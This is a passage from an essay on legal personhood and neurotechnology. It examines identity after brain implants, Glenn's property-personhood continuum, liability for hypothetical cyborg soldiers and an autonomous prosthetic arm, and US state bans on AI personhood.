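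Her case is also a problem for any test that counts replaced parts. The device read signals from her brain but replaced no part of it. She felt she had lost herself when it was removed, even though the removal brought her body closer to its original state.

Other participants reacted differently. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert and three colleagues interviewed six patients who received the same kind of advisory implant in its first human trial. Some of what the patients said resembled Leggett's account of greater control, but the researchers also found radical distress and a rupture of identity while the device was in place. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that another participant came to feel there was somebody in her head. So an implant of this type may strengthen one patient's sense of self and disturb another's.

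The most reassuring evidence comes from a device that intervenes in the brain far more directly, detecting abnormal activity in people with epilepsy and responding with electrical stimulation. Tobias Haeusermann and colleagues followed 12 patients and their family caregivers for two years and found no change in the patients' personality or sense of self, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. This may be because the device works without its user having to do anything, whereas Leggett had to read the warnings and act on them, so they became part of how she made decisions. The groups were small and the devices different, so this is only a guess. However, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease after deep brain stimulation for *I Miss Being Me*, cite growing evidence that a significant number of such patients have psychiatric changes after surgery.

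Gilbert is an author of most of the work that reports disrupted identity, and two of these studies draw on the same small trial. Cook helped write up both Leggett's case and the trial's original results. This overlap does not make the interviews unreliable, but independent teams would need to find disrupted identity in other patients before anyone could say how common it is. Recent work adds little evidence of this kind. *AI-driven neural implants for vision and hearing* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of users' views to sensory implants. *Toward a humanized technology* (2026) argues that brain-computer interfaces can destabilise identity by blurring the line between self and machine, but its argument is theoretical and starts from Erich Fromm's psychology.

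For a patient in Leggett's position, a separate legal identity would probably make things worse. She agreed to join the trial before she had the implant. If the implant had made her a new person in law, that person would never have consented to the trial, but she would also have no claim to any promise the company made to the earlier participant. As one continuous person, she can hold the company to its promises and seek compensation for what the removal did to her. Tubig and Gilbert, in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, treat the removal of such implants as an ethical problem for clinical trials. Researchers can address this now by settling before surgery who will pay to maintain a device when the trial ends and whether a participant may keep it.

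## Where would a cyborg stand between property and person?

Leggett was already a person when she joined the trial, so nobody had to decide whether she counted as one. The cyborg soldiers in Glenn's thesis had no life before the machine, so a judge who wanted to protect them would need a reason that does not depend on birth. Glenn proposes the property-personhood continuum, a scale on which a being can have some rights but not all.

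### How the continuum works

Glenn puts land, inanimate objects and anything else that cannot suffer at the bottom, as property. Quasi-property comes next, an idea she traces to an 1872 Rhode Island decision on dead bodies and finds again in recent disputes over frozen embryos. Someone with a quasi-property right may decide what happens to the thing but may not sell it. Beings toward the middle have a few basic rights, mostly negative liberties such as freedom from torture, imprisonment and violation of their bodies. The fully rational and autonomous person is at the top, and can also vote and run her own life, but has corresponding duties.

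Glenn uses a balancing test to place a being on a continuum between property and person. The more rational, autonomous or communicative the being appears, the more rights it gets. She applies the test to imaginary chimpanzees that have human vocal cords, some of whom speak about as well as a child under five. A court that had to choose between property and person might well choose property, because full personhood for a chimpanzee would seem absurd. With a continuum, the court could forbid vivisection and close confinement without giving chimpanzees the right to vote.

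Legislators can do some of this without a continuum. Glenn reports in her 2018 chapter that New Zealand banned research on humanity's closest ape relatives. The ban did not require anyone to decide how much of a person an ape is. The continuum would be more useful where legislators have not acted and someone asks a court to intervene.

Glenn argues that American judges have already built something like her scale. Children cannot vote and legally incompetent adults cannot make all their own decisions, yet nobody may experiment on them just because they cannot communicate. But although the law lets these people do less for themselves than other adults, they are no less persons. A newborn can inherit a house, and whoever manages it must do so for her benefit, whereas an owner can manage his property for his own benefit.

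Glenn's test also has an internal tension. It puts the inability to suffer at the bottom of the scale and reason at the top, yet she criticises Immanuel Kant for tying dignity to rational choice, which leaves out infants, people in comas and people with severe mental disabilities. She is harsher about the theologian Joseph Fletcher, whose fifteen marks of personhood include minimum intelligence and self-control, and calls his stress on intelligence degrading to people who lack it. But she then suggests that his list might be useful if personhood were a matter of degree. Her continuum therefore keeps much of his list and removes only the threshold for being a person.

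Glenn also cites a scale that fits Collins better, from the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin. It ranks possessions by how closely they are tied to their owner's life, from things anyone could swap for money to things that are personal. On Radin's scale, a custom-built chair deserves more protection than a spare tyre, and Collins does not have to be placed anywhere between property and person.

### The soldiers and their makers

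The soldiers, whose intellect runs on donated brain tissue, can talk and reason, so Glenn's test would put them well above property. A court using the continuum could at least stop the government from destroying the ones who only ran away. It could also protect the violent rebels from summary destruction, but they would have to answer for the damage, because Glenn wants duties to increase with rights. In her 2007 lecture, she called this "proportional autonomy", though she accepted that children and animals may have some rights with few duties.

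The makers would share the liability. Glenn compares them to parents, who may be responsible for what their children do, and says that creators of sentient beings are responsible to an "indeterminate, but definite" degree. She does not say how a court should divide the liability.

Suppose the rebel soldiers wreck a town's water plant. The soldiers chose to do it, but the government built armed beings that could reason and then gave them strong cause to revolt. If both are at fault, a judge might assign each a percentage of the blame, as American courts often do when there are several wrongdoers. But the soldiers own nothing, so the town could collect only from the government, and only if the law allowed the town to sue.

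The comparison with parents would not help the town much. American parents are generally liable for a child's wrongs only if they supervised the child carelessly, though most states also make them liable by statute, usually up to a cap, for deliberate damage. A maker would owe more under the rules for defective products or dangerous animals. Glenn's scheme could also encourage makers to build soldiers that are harder to control, because a maker's share of responsibility would shrink as the soldiers became more autonomous. She could avoid this by holding the maker liable in addition to the soldier, rather than splitting a fixed total between them, which would also fit her remarks about creators better.

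Glenn gives liability as a reason to adopt the continuum, since under the present division a court "cannot hold a piece of property liable". That isn't quite true, because the shipyard in the Jack-O-Lantern case sued the ship, which had an owner throughout. Roman lawyers went further, as Deibel and Deibel (2025) explain in *Forgotten Boundaries in Law*. A slave was legally a thing, but his master could grant him a fund, the *peculium*, that let him take on responsibility under contracts. Claims called noxal actions covered the harm that slaves did to others.

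These devices compensated people who dealt with slaves but did nothing to free the slaves. A modern court could likewise make sure the town gets its money while the soldiers remain property. The case for giving the soldiers rights therefore has to rest on the facts that they reason, that they may be able to suffer, and that some of them want to be free.

The closest thing to an official decision on such beings is a patent refusal. In 1998, Glenn recounts, the biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied to patent a "humanzee", part human and part chimpanzee, to provoke a debate. The Patent Office refused, citing the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery. This is only mildly encouraging for the soldiers, because patent examiners do not decide who is a slave, and a patent lets its holder stop others from making or selling an invention, which is different from owning a particular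 creature.

### An arm that acts on its own

A self-directing prosthesis raises a different problem. Everyone agrees that its wearer is a person, but there is doubt about whether the prosthesis's movements are his own acts. In *The legal ambiguity of advanced assistive bionic prosthetics*, a 2021 article in *Clinical Ethics*, Jaynes imagines a retired sergeant, Güntherson, who lost his left arm in combat and is testing a replacement whose software learns from his nervous system. A nurse accuses him of groping her during several rehabilitation sessions. He is confused and indignant. The arm gives him no sense of touch, and after a training period it is meant to move without conscious thought, as a natural arm does.

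Jaynes has the court consider the possible culprits in order. The court first asks whether Güntherson intended the touching. If he did not, and the arm did not malfunction, the court looks at the manufacturer for making the device so sensitive, the programmer for writing such effective code, and the clinic's technicians for changing the settings. If none of them is at fault, Jaynes proposes that the court ask whether the software is sentient.

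That last step does not follow. Harm can happen without a crime, and a nurse can seek compensation without showing that the arm had a guilty mind. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that it was careless. An arm that gropes people while working as designed may well have a design defect.

The criminal case depends on what happened between the impulse and the movement. The law does not punish people for impulses they suppress. If the arm acted on a signal before Güntherson could stop it, the designers removed his chance to control himself, and they should bear most of the responsibility. After the first complaint, however, he knows what the arm may do. If he keeps wearing it near the nurse without telling anyone, he could be at fault for that even if he never intended any of the touching. A trial judge with the device's records and a good expert witness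 could probably settle most of this, though Jaynes suggests that only the US Supreme Court might be able to handle some of the nuances.

Barfield and Williams (2017), in *Law, Cyborgs, and Technologically Enhanced Brains*, point out that a manufacturer may escape liability if someone else altered the product after it left the factory. This affects hobbyists who modify their own implants and clinics that adjust them. They also consider a hacker who takes over a brain implant and influences its user to commit a crime. They suggest that the criminal intent could then have come from the hacker, and that courts might call software experts to look for tampering, much as defence lawyers already present brain scans.

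Neither article requires a new legal status for the user. Deibel and Deibel make a similar point about harm to users, arguing that hacking or manipulating someone's neurotechnology already violates bodily and mental integrity under the law of civil wrongs, and may break duties of good faith under a contract. Proving who did it will often be harder than showing that it was unlawful.

### One step below a full person

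In 2018, Glenn drew the continuum as a diagram running from inanimate objects to full personhood. Between them, in order, are part-human chimeras, fetuses and embryos outside the womb, androids and AI, cognitively impaired people and cyborgs. She cautions in the caption that the figure is "not to denote or advocate a particular status for a specific entity".

Whether the diagram raises or lowers a cyborg's status depends on which cyborg Glenn means. A place just below full personhood would be an enormous promotion for the manufactured soldiers. It would be a demotion for Collins, whom she had called a cyborg in a subtitle six years earlier, because he could already vote, sign contracts and sue an airline. The diagram would also demote cognitively impaired people, whom she places lower still. An Alzheimer's patient with one of the brain implants she mentions would be both a cyborg and cognitively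 impaired.

Glenn's caption and her next figure, a pyramid of life with enhanced humans at the top alongside sentient AI, are reasons not to treat the ranking as a proposal. But her balancing test has the same problem as the ranking. Before his operation, Johnny Ray would have appeared far less rational and communicative than he was, so his claim to rights would have been weaker under Glenn's test. His claim would have become stronger when the implant let him spell, and weaker again if the implant had failed, when he would have most needed someone to respect his rights.

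A scale based on ability could also disadvantage people without implants, because an ordinary adult would rank below anyone more rational. Hubbard warns in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) that radical enhancement might make personhood "more a function of degree than kind", and that greatly enhanced people might have legitimate grounds to regard ordinary humans as developmentally disabled.

Glenn herself warned in her thesis that judges could use the continuum's flexibility to take rights from weak or disabled people and to justify racism, as the Supreme Court did in *Dred Scott*, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens. In 2018, she called this "the dark side of the continuum model". Her remedy is a minimum set by statute. She recommends language from the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982: every form of life is unique, "warranting respect regardless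 of its worth to man".

The sentence Glenn quotes from the Charter would be a weak safeguard. It comes from the preamble, and the Charter is a non-binding resolution about conservation that only the United States voted against. The sentence is about what humans owe to other organisms, and it offers a disabled woman no more protection than it offers any other living thing. A being that is mostly machine might not count as a form of life.

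In the thesis, Glenn also recommends a better definition, by Rachel Fishman, who proposed that "human being" should include anyone born of the egg and sperm of human parents, whether or not scientists had altered the embryo. That covers every disabled person and every patient with an implant, without requiring anyone to take a test. The other half of Fishman's definition covers genetically altered animals with at least one higher faculty, such as reasoning or speech, so the soldiers would probably not qualify. In the lecture, Glenn restated this half as covering "any entity" with such a faculty, which would include the soldiers and perhaps a good deal of software. By 2018 she had dropped Fishman's definition but kept the Charter.

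A well-drafted minimum would prevent enslavement and vivisection, because nobody could fall below it. But a court could still move someone down from full personhood to that minimum, where she would be safe from torture but might lose the right to vote, marry or sign a lease. Disabled people need a guarantee of equal status, and a continuum cannot easily provide one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Hubbard quotes, comes much closer by stating that everyone has the right to recognition "everywhere as a person before the law".

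### A statute about infants and a case about toys

Glenn claims that American law limits natural persons to humans. She cites section 8 of title 1 of the US Code, which she reads as defining humans as members of the species *Homo sapiens*. Congress enacted that section as the Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002. Under it, the words "person" and "human being" in federal statutes "include every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". Glenn leaves out the reference to infants and treats "include" as if it introduced a full definition. The section ensures that these infants count as persons but does not list everyone who does, and section 1 of the same title includes corporations among persons. Glenn was closer to the truth in 2007, when she stated that there was no statutory definition of a person.

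Read correctly, the section does not threaten anyone with an implant. It does not help the soldiers, because they were never born, but it does not exclude them either.

Her use of *Toy Biz v. United States*, the tariff case about action figures, is less well supported, and MacDonald-Glenn herself expected the decision to become outdated. The importer of figures of the X-Men and other Marvel characters wanted to pay the 6.8 percent duty on toys instead of the 12 percent duty on dolls that customs officials had charged. The judge was interpreting the word "only" in the tariff, which defined dolls as representing "only human beings", so a figure with claws or robotic parts could fall outside the category even if its character was otherwise human.

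### Two routes to personhood

In 2018, Glenn wrote that most scholars who consider these technologies favor status by degrees, and she cited Hubbard and the legal scholar Jessica Berg among them. Neither fits that description well. In *Of Elephants and Embryos* (2007), Berg argues that an entity can be a legal person on either of two bases, as a natural person or as a juridical one. She mentions a Louisiana statute that makes embryos outside the womb juridical persons who can sue and be sued. Glenn places such embryos near the property end of her diagram. Louisiana's legislators gave them this status without claiming that they reason or communicate, so legal status need not depend on ability.

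Hubbard uses ability mainly as a threshold. He argues that an artificial being that passes his test should own itself unless there is a very good reason to refuse. To pass, it must be able to interact with its surroundings, think and communicate in complex ways, have a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and be able to live in a community with others based on at least mutual self-interest. He is close to Glenn in accepting that children and mentally incompetent adults may have a lesser degree of personhood. But he holds that all humans are entitled to some degree of it whatever their abilities, and he expects even radically altered humans to pass his test.

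The soldiers who escape and seek refuge would probably pass too. The violent ones are harder to judge, because they declare themselves superior and attack the community they would have to live in. Still, human criminals remain persons, and someone may be able to live with others even if they haven't done so. Hubbard also allows that people may have reason to limit the rights of artificial beings that could replace humans as the dominant species. A frightened government would be quick to invoke that exception.

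Barfield and Williams take the most useful approach for people with implants. They start from the rights that these people already have and ask what could infringe them, which doesn't require ranking anyone between property and person. They ask whether police could search an implant's memory without a warrant, and whether a company could own the copyright in software that helps someone think. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court set strict limits on forcibly medicating a defendant to make him fit for trial. Barfield and Williams ask whether a government could edit the software in a defendant's brain for the same purpose, and they think that should count as a human rights violation.

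Deibel and Deibel give Glenn some historical support, arguing that the categories of person and thing were never completely stable and that in Rome personhood depended on the capacity to own property. Today, however, all human beings are persons by virtue of being born. Because this rule does not depend on how well someone reasons or speaks, it secures personhood for patients with implants, which Glenn's continuum cannot do. Legislators could keep the rule and create a separate legal status for manufactured beings, giving them the right to go to court, protection from destruction and a fund to pay for any harm they do.

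Some states have moved in the opposite direction. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and Idaho adopted a similar ban in 2022. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property. These measures target software, so they should not affect the status of a human with software in her head. They would prevent a court from treating the software in Güntherson's arm as a person, leaving the user, the clinic and the companies to answer for what it does. Their effect on the soldiers is less clear, because a lawyer could argue that an intellect running on human brain tissue is not artificial.

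A patient's particular decision is more likely to be challenged than her legal status. If an implant uses AI to predict her words and she uses it to agree to sell her house, the buyer or her relatives may later dispute whether she or the software made the agreement. A ban on AI personhood would not settle the dispute, because the court would still have to decide whether she understood the words and meant to send them.
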